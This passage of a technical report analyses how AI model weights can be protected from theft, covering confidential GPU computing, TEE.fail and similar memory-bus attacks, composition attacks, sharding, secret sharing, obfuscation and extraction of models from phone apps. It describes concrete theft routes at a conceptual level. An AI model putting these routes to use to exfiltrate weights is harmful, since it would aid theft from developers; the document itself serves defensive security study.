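NVIDIA's description of Vera Rubin, its newest generation, is no clearer about whether the memory is encrypted. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" across 72 GPUs and 36 processors, but access control could also achieve this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that data is encrypted as it travels between the GPUs and processors, which again concerns the links rather than the memory. Encrypting the memory itself would take a lot of hardware. VentureBeat lists a memory speed of about 22 TB per second for each Rubin GPU. If each circuit encrypted 2 billion AES blocks per second, the GPU would need about 690 circuits to keep up.

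The difference matters for an attacker who opens the GPU's package and probes the memory, but not for one who controls only the host's software, since access control blocks that attacker either way. Gu and colleagues consider physical probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and both they and NVIDIA exclude it from the attacks that confidential mode should stop.

NVLink is easier to reach. Jain and colleagues describe it as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves it unencrypted. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could expose this traffic, although equipment for recording NVLink is probably harder to get than equipment for PCIe. The example server's eight H200s are Hopper GPUs, so it has this weakness. During normal serving, NVLink carries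 mostly intermediate results, and it carries weights only when one GPU copies them to another.

NVIDIA does not support GPU sharing through MPS or MIG in confidential mode, and each GPU belongs to a single VM. An attack like GPUBreach would therefore have to start inside the developer's own VM, not with another customer on the same GPU.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid tested confidential mode on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same machine with the same disks and model files, once with confidential mode and TDX on and once with both off. This design isolates the overhead well. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low overhead figures, but they also published the unfavorable results.

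With the best settings, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5 percent of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. NVIDIA also reports minimal slowdowns in its tests of Qwen 3.5. With standard software, however, a small model on one GPU lost up to 39 percent.

The calculations themselves do not slow down, because the GPU still works on plaintext. The losses come from encrypted communication, and much of the cost is a fixed delay per command. Each time the processor tells the GPU to start an operation, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. In a test with vLLM and a 9-billion-parameter model, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of writing an answer:

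- expected delay: 185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds
- measured delay: 6.79 − 4.51 = 2.28 milliseconds

The delay reduced throughput by a third. The delay matters less when the server handles many users at once, because each step then takes longer. Operators can also use CUDA graphs, which record a series of operations so the processor can start them all with one command. In a simplified test program, this reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

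The 39 percent loss came instead from the GPU sitting idle. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the processor is still copying the previous one, but confidential mode makes the serving program wait for each copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate thread solves most of the problem, but Asad and Grunseid had to modify the serving software to do this.

| Source of the delay | Large loss in the tests | What helps | Result with the change |
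|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate commands | Steps 141% longer | CUDA graphs | Steps 4% longer |
| Waiting for each token to be copied | 39% of throughput | A separate thread for copying | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| NVLink encryption while serving | 14.4% of throughput | Splitting the model across fewer GPUs | About 1.5% on four GPUs, with longer answers |
| NVLink encryption while training | Steps 24% longer, with 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | Steps about 13% longer |

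The results in the last column come partly from different models and workloads, so they don't show the effect of each change alone. Answer length had a particularly large effect. On eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4 percent with 256-token answers to 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Single measurements also varied by about 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

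Loading is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second for encrypted transfers from the processor to a GPU, against 51.6 GB per second without encryption. At those speeds, each GPU's 84 GB of weights would take roughly 8 to 24 seconds to load instead of under 2. The delay is minor when the weights must first be read from storage, which takes 5 to 15 minutes, but operators who keep idle models in RAM and load them onto GPUs on demand would notice it.

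### Attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks on processor TEEs. Each attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket, and requires both physical access to the server and control of its software. A dishonest cloud employee might have both.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Processor protection affected | What the researchers obtained |
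|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protected data on SGX, false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secret keys, including Intel attestation keys |

SGX is an older Intel feature that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. TEE.fail is the most important of the three for AI servers, because current AI servers use DDR5 and confidential VMs.

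WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt RAM, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Suppose a signing program writes one value to an address when a bit of its secret key is 0 and another value when the bit is 1. An attacker who records the ciphertexts A, B, B, A at that address knows that the bits are 0110 or 1001, without decrypting anything. Real attacks need more analysis but use the same kind of repetition.

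Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts and passes its checks, then redirects the processor to other memory locations. The attacker can use this to make the processor decrypt captured data or accept old data as current.

Repetition doesn't reveal the model directly, because most blocks of weights are different and appear only once. An attacker gains much more by stealing an attestation key, which they can use to sign a report stating that an ordinary VM is a confidential VM running the approved image. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because users rely on the processor's report to confirm that a confidential VM controls the GPU. The key service could then send the weight key to a VM whose memory the attacker can read. That VM could run on a different server from the one that held the attestation key.

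Intel and AMD responded that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but they also list protection against interposers on DDR memory as a goal, and TEE.fail used such a device two months later.

A lasting fix would require processors to encrypt repeated data differently each time and to detect when someone replays old data. Until a server has such a processor, the operator has to keep attackers away from the memory modules. The key service can also accept attestation reports only from processors that the developer knows are in guarded buildings, so that it rejects reports signed with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere.

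### Letting only the accelerator decrypt

These attacks would be much less useful if the system didn't have to trust the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can get the key that decrypts the weights. The host passes along ciphertext it can't read, so it doesn't need its own TEE.

*Ascend-CC*, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, keeps the accelerator's memory unreadable to the host. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks the order of the tasks it receives. Someone who records the host's RAM would find neither the weights nor their key.

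Checking the order matters because the untrusted host still tells the accelerator what to do. Take the small layer with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). If the host can choose the input and ask for the layer's output, it can recover all four weights:

- The input (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which is the first column.
- The input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), which is the second column.

Multiplying by a matrix and returning a result are normal operations, so checking each operation's signature would not reveal the theft. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Firmware can prevent it by requiring each layer's output to go to the next layer and letting only the final answer leave the accelerator. Developers could also combine many operations into one larger program and verify that that program does not leak weights.

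The SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. For servers that hold the most valuable weights, it asks for accelerators that:

- control access to their own memory, so that even an administrator of the host cannot override the protection
- keep keys in storage that the host cannot read
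- encrypt the links between chips
- run only signed code and prevent composition attacks
- resist or detect tampering wherever data is in plaintext, including the computing cores and memory

The draft finds that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's TEE, and because NVIDIA does not promise protection from sophisticated physical attacks. TEE.fail supports the concern about relying on the processor, since an attack on the processor was enough to undermine trust in the GPU.

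New accelerators take years to design, so the draft urges AI companies to negotiate with manufacturers early. It does not settle whether suitable chips will be available in time, or whether checking every task is practical for training and research. An accelerator-only design would also require more trust in one manufacturer, because the manufacturer's firmware would have to enforce rules that the VM now helps enforce.

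### Approved code that leaks the weights

Attestation shows which code started but cannot show that the code is safe. Suppose the approved image contains a version of vLLM with the flaw in its video decoder. Its hash is correct, so the key service releases the key. An attacker then sends a malicious video, runs code inside the serving process and reads the weights. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the processor and GPU decrypt the data for any code inside the protected area.

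NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes vulnerable inference code, malicious VM images, side channels and physical attacks. Ordinary mistakes can also cause leaks. For example, if the VM writes a core dump to an unencrypted drive, the dump contains plaintext even though the host could not read the original memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small program that only loads and runs the model, uses as few outside libraries as possible, and communicates with the outside through a single narrow channel. Because the program doesn't contain the weights or other secrets, its source code can be open to inspection. The same program can run different models, so it may not need frequent changes.

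Inspecting the source code does not reveal whether someone has tampered with the software that turns it into the finished image. A reproducible build helps detect such tampering. The developer and the cloud provider each build the image from the same source code and compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither side has secretly added anything, unless both used the same compromised tools.

Even correct code has to return output to users, and a TEE does not limit how much data leaves the server. A developer therefore still needs an egress limit in case the approved program has a flaw.

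### Use in training and at frontier developers

Confidential training is possible on a single server but harder to extend across a data center. Asad and Grunseid trained two models, with about 41 and 43 billion parameters, on eight B200 GPUs. They found that confidential computing made each training step 11 to 13 percent longer with 16-bit arithmetic or tuned settings. They did not test training across several servers.

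Large training runs depend on network cards that read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode does not support this, so the data has to pass through both servers' processors. In the reinforcement learning example, each GPU in a replica receives 84 GB of new weights per update, which would take at least 8 seconds at about 10 GB per second. That delay would be small if updates came every five minutes but serious if they came every few seconds.

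A newer standard called TDISP could reduce this problem by letting GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, without bounce buffers. The processor, GPU and network card would all have to support it. Asad and Grunseid write that hardware and driver support was not yet available for their system.

Confidential mode also blocks performance tools whose measurements could reveal protected data, so training teams would have to use those tools on a separate debugging cluster.

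Protecting the weights only during serving leaves earlier copies exposed. For the most sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a TEE from the beginning, or training on well-secured ordinary servers and destroying the plaintext copies after encrypting the finished weights. The second option is easier today, but it leaves the weights readable throughout training, which can last for months.

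There is little public evidence that frontier developers use this hardware. Anthropic co-wrote a detailed design for confidential inference, but the design does not show how the company runs its own models. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI but states that this does not imply endorsement. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing the hashes of its approved images and letting outside auditors check that its key service releases weights only to those images.

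## Splitting weights across many servers

When a model runs on several servers, each one may store only part of the weights, which can limit what a thief gets from a single server. But engineers choose how to split a model for speed and memory, not secrecy, and under one common method all the weights still pass through every server.

### What each device stores and receives

*Tensor parallelism* cuts every matrix into slices. In the small layer with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), one GPU could store the first row and calculate 13 while another stores the second row and calculates 15. *Pipeline parallelism* gives each device a block of complete layers, and each device passes its results to the next.

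*Expert parallelism* is used for mixture-of-experts models. Most layers in these models contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Each device stores different experts, plus its own copy of most other weights.

*Fully sharded data parallelism* also gives each device a slice of every layer. But each device calculates with complete layers, so it has to collect the missing slices from the others. *SimpleFSDP* (2024), a paper on training software, describes how a device gathers the weights it needs, uses them, then immediately discards them to save memory.

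| Method | Weights a device stores | What it receives from other devices | Weights a thief can collect there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every matrix | Intermediate results | The slices |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some complete layers | Intermediate results | Those layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some experts and most other weights | Intermediate results | What it stores |
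| Fully sharded data parallelism | A slice of every layer | The other slices, one layer at a time | The whole model |

Large systems often combine these methods. Splitting a model among the GPUs of one server adds little protection, because an attacker with root access to that server can usually reach all of them.

### How much one server reveals

For expert parallelism, a simple formula gives the share of the model that one server holds:

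visible fraction = (R + E/N) / (R + E)

R is the number of parameters copied to every server, E is the number of parameters in the experts, and N is the number of servers that share the experts. The formula assumes that each expert is on only one server and that every server has the same number of experts.

For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a model with 671 billion parameters. The model has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers. That makes E about 654 billion, which leaves about 17 billion for R. As a check, each token uses eight of these experts per layer, or about 20 billion parameters. Adding R gives about 37 billion, which matches the number of parameters per token that DeepSeek reports.

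With 40 servers, each one holds (17 + 654/40) / 671, or about 5 percent of the model. DeepSeek described using 40 servers for decoding (writing the answer) and groups of four for prefilling (reading the prompt). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later DeepSeek layout with 18 servers for decoding. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports tests of the whole model on one server with eight H200 GPUs, like the example server.

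| Layout | Servers | Share per server by the formula | Share with the actual placement of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single server | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, prefilling | 4 | 27% | Up to 30% |
| DeepSeek, decoding, later layout | 18 | 8% | Up to 9% |
| DeepSeek, decoding, earlier layout | 40 | 5% | 5–6% |

The actual shares are slightly higher because DeepSeek runs extra copies of the busiest experts. It also reconsiders which experts to copy about every 10 minutes, so an attacker who stays on one server may see more of the model over time.

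A thief would choose a prefilling server over a decoding server because the prefilling server holds about five times as much of the weights. Each added server reduces the share per server by less than the one before. With 80 servers, each would still hold almost 4 percent of the weights, and no number of servers can reduce the share below R / (R + E), or 2.5 percent.

### Gathering in fully sharded training

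Fully sharded training goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing memory use. In its example, ordinary training of a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs 120 GB on every device for the weights, gradients and optimizer data. Splitting all of these among 64 devices reduces this to 1.9 GB per device. Between computations, each device then holds 1/64 of the model.

During each training step, however, every device goes through the whole model:

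1. It gathers the slices of the first layer from the other devices, calculates with the complete layer and frees the memory.
2. It does the same for each later layer until it reaches the model's output.
3. It works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, gathering each layer again.
4. It updates only its own slice of the weights.

*ZeRO++* (2023) confirms that the devices gather all the weights twice per step. Code inside the training process on one device could therefore save each layer as it arrives and have the complete model by the end of the step. At two bytes per parameter, the example's weights take up 15 GB, and a PCIe link can copy them to RAM in about a quarter of a second. If a larger model's layers arrive too fast to copy them all, a thief could save one layer per step. The layers would come from slightly different versions of the model, but would probably still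 work together.

The software also arranges the data in a way that makes it easier to steal. According to *SS-HSDP* (2026), the slices arrive interleaved, and PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, then assembles each matrix into one unbroken block.

Splitting weights across servers gives some protection against an attacker who can read a device's memory only once, because a single dump contains only that device's slice and the layers it is using at that moment. It gives little protection against an attacker who can run code for a whole step.

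Combining methods can restore the limit on how much of the model each server holds. DeepSeek trained V3 with the layers divided into 16 pipeline stages and each layer's experts spread over eight servers. It also used ZeRO-1, a milder form of sharding that splits only the optimizer's data. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) notes that ZeRO-1 also gathers the updated weights after each step. In DeepSeek's layout, however, a device needs only the weights for its own layers and experts. That works out to about 2 percent of the model per server.

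The frequent weight transfers in reinforcement learning can undo such a limit. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a fully sharded trainer gathers each layer on a GPU, gives the matrices their standard names and sends them to six inference engines. After every step, it transfers about 260 GB, which is everything except one large table that the engines already have. An attacker on the sending server could collect these weights already labeled. The *fabric-lib* software avoids this central point by having each training GPU send its own part of the weights directly to the inference GPUs that need it. A controller works out these transfers in advance.

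### Does a thief have to breach every server?

If a model is split among N servers and an attacker has a probability p of breaching each one independently, the probability of breaching all of them is pᴺ. With p at 10 percent, that is 1 in 10,000 for four servers and 1 in 10⁴⁰ for forty.

The second number is meaningless in practice because breaches of servers in one cluster are not independent. Suppose the attacker also has a probability c of taking over something all the servers depend on. The total probability is then c + (1 − c) × pᴺ. If c is 1 percent, the result is about 1.01 percent with four servers and 1 percent with forty, so the extra 36 servers add almost no protection.

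Guo and Tomlinson describe a management zone from which administrators configure a cluster's servers, manage accounts and schedule jobs with software such as Slurm or Kubernetes. An attacker who controls the scheduler may be able to start a program on every server at once. The servers also usually run the same software image, so one flaw or malicious library can affect them all. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that targeted PyTorch through a malicious package called torchtriton.

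Servers that run a model together also have to trust one another. vLLM's *Security* page warns that traffic between them is insecure by default. PyTorch's communication software sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks, so operators have to keep the servers on an isolated network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes a flaw in older vLLM versions that let an attacker who controlled the primary server run code on all the others. The flaw affected only models split across servers by tensor parallelism and run on an engine that has been off by default since version 0.8.0.

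Splitting also gives an attacker more servers to try. If each of 40 servers has an independent 1 percent chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 33 percent. A single breached server would expose about 5 percent of the model under expert parallelism, but could expose all of it under fully sharded training.

A thief may not need the split copy if a complete one exists elsewhere. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model with a trillion parameters, describes uploading weight updates to a shared storage bucket after every training step, for inference clusters in the US and Europe. According to *NeMo-DCR* (2026), the inference company Fireworks rebuilds the full model in each region that generates answers. In *ModelLess* (2026), a new inference engine can copy its weights from a running one, so an attacker whose program passes as a new engine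 might receive the model without access to storage.

The encrypted weight file can cause the same problem. Each of the 40 servers needs only its own part, but if a server's credentials and key open the whole file, a thief on that server can load the rest. An operator can prevent this by encrypting each part with a separate key and giving each server only the keys it needs. That is harder when servers regularly exchange experts, as in DeepSeek's layout.

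Protection depends more on how many separate administrators, schedulers and key services a thief would have to defeat than on the number of servers, and in many clusters a thief would have to defeat only one.

### What part of a model is worth

A thief with one of DeepSeek's 40 decoding servers would have nearly all the weights outside the experts, but only about eight of the 256 experts in each layer. The router picks eight experts for every token, and on average the thief would have only one in 32 of the experts it picks. With a prefilling server, the thief would have slightly more than one in four. The thief could force the router to use only the stolen experts, but the model would then do most of its calculations with the wrong ones.

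Research on pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller) shows that some models can lose several layers and still work fairly well, especially after a little retraining. This is only weak evidence that stolen parts are useful, because someone pruning a model has all of it and can test which parts matter least, while a thief gets only what the server held.

The thief could also keep the stolen weights fixed and train replacements for the missing ones. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, but they measure a different case, in which the thief has every layer but the layers no longer fit together. They altered the layers of Llama-3.2-1B so that each layer's output was in the wrong form for the next. The combined model performed about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a given quality took at least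 60 percent of the computation needed to reach that quality from scratch.

For a model that cost $78 million to train, 60 percent is about $47 million. That cost would deter most criminals but not the most capable states, although those states could also afford to train their own models. The 60 percent figure comes from a small model, and missing layers may cost more or less to replace than mismatched ones.

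Stolen parts of the weights are probably worth most to a thief who already has a related model. If the target is a public model with additional training, the thief can fill the gaps with the public weights. The result would lack some of the additional training but might still work. Even a part that is useless on its own reveals matrix sizes and other details of the architecture.

### Cryptographic secret sharing

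People sometimes compare sharding to secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into pieces so that anyone holding too few of them learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known version in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the weight 2, any two of three servers should be able to recover it, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The owner picks a random number, say 7, and calculates 2 + 7x for each server:

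- Server 1 gets 2 + 7 = 9.
- Server 2 gets 2 + 14 = 16, which leaves 5.
- Server 3 gets 2 + 21 = 23, which leaves 1.

Servers 1 and 2 can together compute that each step adds 7, since 9 + 7 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Subtracting 7 from 9 gives the secret, 2. Server 1's number alone reveals nothing, because 9 fits every possible secret. For example, the secret would be 0 if the random number were 9, and 1 if it were 8.

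Ordinary sharding leaves each server's portion of the weights in plaintext, so a thief who steals half of the shards gets roughly half of the weights. With secret sharing, a thief who has too few shares to reconstruct the weights has only random numbers.

Protecting a whole model this way takes a lot of storage and computation. Each share is as large as the secret, so sharing 671 GB among 40 servers would take up almost 27 TB. The servers would also have to use multiparty computation to run the model without reassembling the weights. Long and colleagues consider the overhead of such cryptographic methods prohibitive at scale.

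Secret sharing is much more practical for the 32-byte decryption key than for the weights themselves. An operator could require shares from two separate key services before a server can decrypt the weights. This protects the stored file, but not the key once it is in the server's memory.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

Pluralis Research, where Long and colleagues work, wants people who don't trust one another to train and run large models together over the internet. Participants can share the revenue only if none of them can take the model and run it alone. Other decentralized projects don't try to stop participants from taking the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), for example, describes sending complete checkpoints to the participants' inference computers, split into shards only to speed up the downloads.

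Pluralis's design uses pipeline parallelism, so each participant's computer holds one stage of the model. Without further protection, a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. The design therefore keeps changing the weights so that stages collected at different times do not fit together.

Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 2, for a combined factor of 12. The first stage generates a random number, 3, and sends it to the second. The first then multiplies its weight by 3 and the second divides its weight by 3, which gives 18 and 2/3, and the combined factor is still 12. Both delete the 3. Later they repeat this with 5, which gives 90 and 2/15. A thief who copied the first stage before this change and the second stage after it has 18 and 2/15, whose product is 2.4 instead of 12.

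In a real model, the random number is a random matrix with millions of entries, and the second stage uses its inverse. To match stages copied at different times, the thief would need to know the product of all the matrices used between the two copies. But participants learn the matrices used while they take part, so stages copied one change apart can still be matched. To prevent this, newcomers have to wait for two changes before they join. In language models, each stage depends on the matrices on both sides of it, so a thief has to collect every stage within three consecutive periods.

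Long and colleagues changed the weights of two models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 times. At 32-bit precision, the models' performance stayed almost the same. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable unless each computer kept a more precise copy of its stage on disk and made the changes there. For the larger model, changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to response times and 10 percent to GPU memory use. Training also worked, but not with the Adam optimizer, because its average of the squared gradient cannot be converted when the weights change.

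The protection depends heavily on what share of the computers the thief controls. Long and colleagues give the probability that the thief collects every stage within three periods as (1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ)ˢ, where p is the thief's share of all the computers, R is the number of replicas and S is the number of stages. The table applies this formula to a model with 10 stages and a change every 30 seconds.

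| Thief's share of the computers | Replicas | Approximate average time to collect the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 40,000 years |
| 1% | 10 | 8 months |
| 5% | 3 | 1 week |
| 10% | 3 | 1 hour |

The formula assumes that the system randomly assigns computers to new stages in every period. Long and colleagues recommend keeping each computer on the same stage, which would make collecting the stages much slower. They also assume that no group controls anywhere near enough computers to run the whole model, but the last row may violate that assumption. Still, colluding participants could defeat the design with far fewer than half of the computers, and a popular model that needs many replicas is easier to steal.

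A thief may also be able to calculate the missing matrices. If the same input passes through the model at both times, the thief can compare the intermediate results to learn how the weights changed, with almost no effort. Long and colleagues consider such attacks impractical and easy to prevent. Their claim deserves testing on a real service, since many services put the same instructions before every user's prompt.

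The 60 percent retraining figure may also be too high. The test made every pair of neighboring layers incompatible, while a model with 10 stages has only nine mismatched boundaries. An attacker might save work by keeping the stolen weights fixed and training only the missing matrices. All the experiments ran on a single machine that simulated the participants.

The design would add little protection inside a company's own data center. An attacker who controls the scheduler or the administrator accounts can copy all the stages at the same moment, so the copies fit together. It would help more against a thief who can reach only one server at a time and needs days to move from one to the next.

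Splitting the weights also creates a safety problem. Long and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody can obtain the complete weights, nobody can inspect them for dangerous behavior or easily shut the model down.

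## Running a model on a machine the attacker controls

When an AI company installs its model on a customer's machine, the customer has the encrypted file, the program that decrypts it and the memory that holds the decrypted weights. Encryption keeps out other people, but the customer can read the memory. Film studios that sell discs have worked on the same problem for about 30 years, and their experience shows how long such protection tends to last.

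### Copy protection for films

DVDs use an encryption system called CSS. Every manufacturer of players received secret keys that could unlock any disc. In 1999, programmers found the barely hidden key in a software player from a company called Xing and released a program called DeCSS that decrypted DVDs. The licensing body could leave Xing's key off new discs, but the CSS cipher, which used 40-bit keys, was so weak that within weeks a programmer named Frank Stevenson had shown how to calculate the keys of other players, including hardware ones. Issuing new keys was then useless, and nobody could replace the cipher in players already sold.

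AACS, the system for HD DVD and Blu-ray, corrected both mistakes by using AES with 128-bit keys and allowing new discs to exclude a compromised player. In late 2006 and early 2007, hobbyists found keys in the memory of software players on ordinary PCs, without having to break the cipher. The licensing body issued new keys that spring, but someone reportedly had a replacement key about a week before the first discs that needed it went on sale.

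For Ultra HD Blu-ray, the industry moved decryption on PCs into SGX, Intel's older trusted execution environment (TEE). *SGX.Fail* (2022) found that PowerDVD, an SGX-based player, could not meet its security goals because fixes for SGX flaws took too long to reach users' computers.

Google's Widevine, which protects streamed video, has a software-only level called L3 and a hardware level called L1, which decrypts and decodes video inside a TEE. In 2019, the security researcher David Buchanan reported recovering a key from L3 by causing errors in its calculations and comparing the results. Google can update the software, but another programmer published a working L3 decryption tool the following year. To limit the damage, streaming services usually send L3 devices only lower-resolution video. L1 is harder to break, but the researcher Qi Zhao broke it on a phone with a Qualcomm chip in 2021.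 Services can block individual devices whose L1 keys have leaked.

Moving to hardware helped more than changing keys. A new key is useful only if attackers take longer to find it than the issuer takes to replace it, and attackers found new AACS keys before they were replaced.

### White-box cryptography

Buchanan's target was an example of white-box cryptography, which is meant to hide a key in a program that the attacker can read and run. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the first white-box design for AES in 2002. It uses lookup tables in place of the calculations that involve the key.

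Suppose one step of a cipher XORs a number from 0 to 3 with the secret key 2. A table of the results for 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 2, 3, 0, 1, and its first entry is the key. To hide the key, the designer renames the results at random, for example changing 0 to 3, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. The table is now 1, 2, 3, 0, and the next table in the program starts by undoing the renaming. An attacker who sees only the new table can't work out the key, because each of the four possible keys could produce that table with some renaming.

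The full AES design needs about 3,000 lookups in 752 KB of tables to hide a 16-byte key. Olivier Billet and colleagues broke it in 2004 by studying the tables of a whole round together. When an attacker joins neighboring tables, the renamings between them cancel out, and the remaining structure reveals the key. The attack takes about a billion steps, few enough for an ordinary computer.

Attackers originally had to understand a program's tables to do this. Joppe Bos and colleagues removed that requirement in 2016 with differential computation analysis. They ran the program on many inputs and recorded which memory it read and wrote. They then guessed the key one byte at a time and compared the predictions for each guess with the recordings, as BarraCUDA later did with electromagnetic signals. Unlike those signals, a software recording has no noise. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a 16-byte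 key takes only 4,096 guesses. The attack recovered the keys of several public implementations from between 16 and 2,000 recorded runs.

The WhibOx contests tested newer designs by inviting some teams to submit programs with hidden keys and others to break them:

| Contest | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, AES | 94 | All broken, the strongest after 28 days |
| 2019, AES | 27 | Three survived the contest, and researchers broke them in 2020 |
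| 2021, digital signatures | 97 | All broken |

Commercial products also keep their designs secret and change them often, so they may take longer to break than the contest entries. Even 28 days can be enough for a payment app that replaces its key every week, but model weights have to stay secret for much longer.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program so well that someone with the code learns only what they could learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.

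The proof constructs programs whose code always reveals a secret. In simplified form, such a program returns a hidden answer when it receives a hidden password. It also accepts other programs as input, and it reveals its secret if the input program gives the right answer to the password. Someone who can only send inputs does not know the password or the answer, so they cannot write a program that passes this test. But someone who has the code can pass it by giving the program a copy of itself, however thoroughly its author has scrambled the code.

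The theorem rules out a universal method, but it leaves open whether particular secrets, such as an AES key or the weights of a neural network, could be hidden in a program. It also permits weaker kinds of obfuscation. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build one of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, from well-studied assumptions. It guarantees only that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size an obfuscated version came from, and it is far too slow for a language model.

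Even perfect obfuscation would not fully protect a model. A thief could copy the entire obfuscated program and run it elsewhere without seeing the weights, though retraining the model would be difficult.

### A hidden key and a readable result

White-box cryptography is most useful when the key is the only secret. A payment app, for example, uses its key to approve purchases, and a criminal who sees one approval cannot produce the next. When a program decrypts weights, however, the output itself is secret. Even if the key is perfectly hidden, decrypting the 16 GB of Llama-3-8B puts the weights in memory as plaintext, where a thief can copy them without the key.

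A developer could try to hide the weights in tables too, so that they never appear in memory. The tables in Chow's design take up about 48,000 times as much space as the key they hide. At the same ratio, the tables for Llama-3-8B would take up about 770 TB, and the same kinds of attack might still recover the weights.

Developer guides describe the same limit. *Encrypt a model*, a guide for users of the Unity game engine, explains how to stop people without the key from reading a model on disk, but the program decrypts the model before running it. OpenVINO suggests using SGX to protect the secrets of the decryption step. If only that step runs in SGX, the plaintext weights would still be in ordinary memory.

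### Models in phone apps

The largest body of evidence about weights on customers' devices comes from phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, examined 46,753 Android apps from the US and China. It found models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41 percent) did not encrypt them.

The researchers then tried to take encrypted models from memory on their own phones, using standard tools for inspecting apps. They selected 82 models but could get only 29 to run, partly because some apps required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered 18 of the 29, or 62 percent, although the paper says 66 percent. Including other apps that used the same models, the result affected 347 apps.

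In most cases, the researchers copied the block of memory holding the decrypted model just before the app released it. This worked because the apps had not erased the memory first. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files together and encrypted the package again. Its models were still readable in memory, because the app had to undo every layer before using them. Some of the models were valuable. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a license to use its models offline.

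Later studies found that many developers still do not encrypt their models. In *SoK* (2024), Nayan, Guo and colleagues repeated the measurement on about 210,000 app packages. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking models, tried the earlier memory method on several apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues examined the models built into Apple's operating systems.

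| Study | What it examined | Share in plaintext | Encrypted models recovered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 Android apps with models | 41% of apps | 18 of 29 that ran |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models from Android apps | 49% of models, or 34% without duplicates | None of 10 |
| *THEMIS* | Several Android apps with encrypted models | Not measured | Slightly more than half |
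| Agyemang and colleagues | 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple systems | 32% | Not tested |

The zero in the table is weak evidence of better protection. Nayan and colleagues used the earlier team's tool, which recognizes only certain file formats, and some apps would not run their models or let the tool inspect them. The THEMIS team had similar trouble because developers write their own decryption functions. It therefore recorded the functions an app calls while its model runs and looked for the data passed between them.

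The Apple figure could be too high. Of the 281 weight files the researchers counted as readable, 43 passed the test only because the sampled numbers were all the same, so they may not contain ordinary weights. Apple may also have seen no reason to hide some of these models, such as one that predicts when a battery will finish charging.

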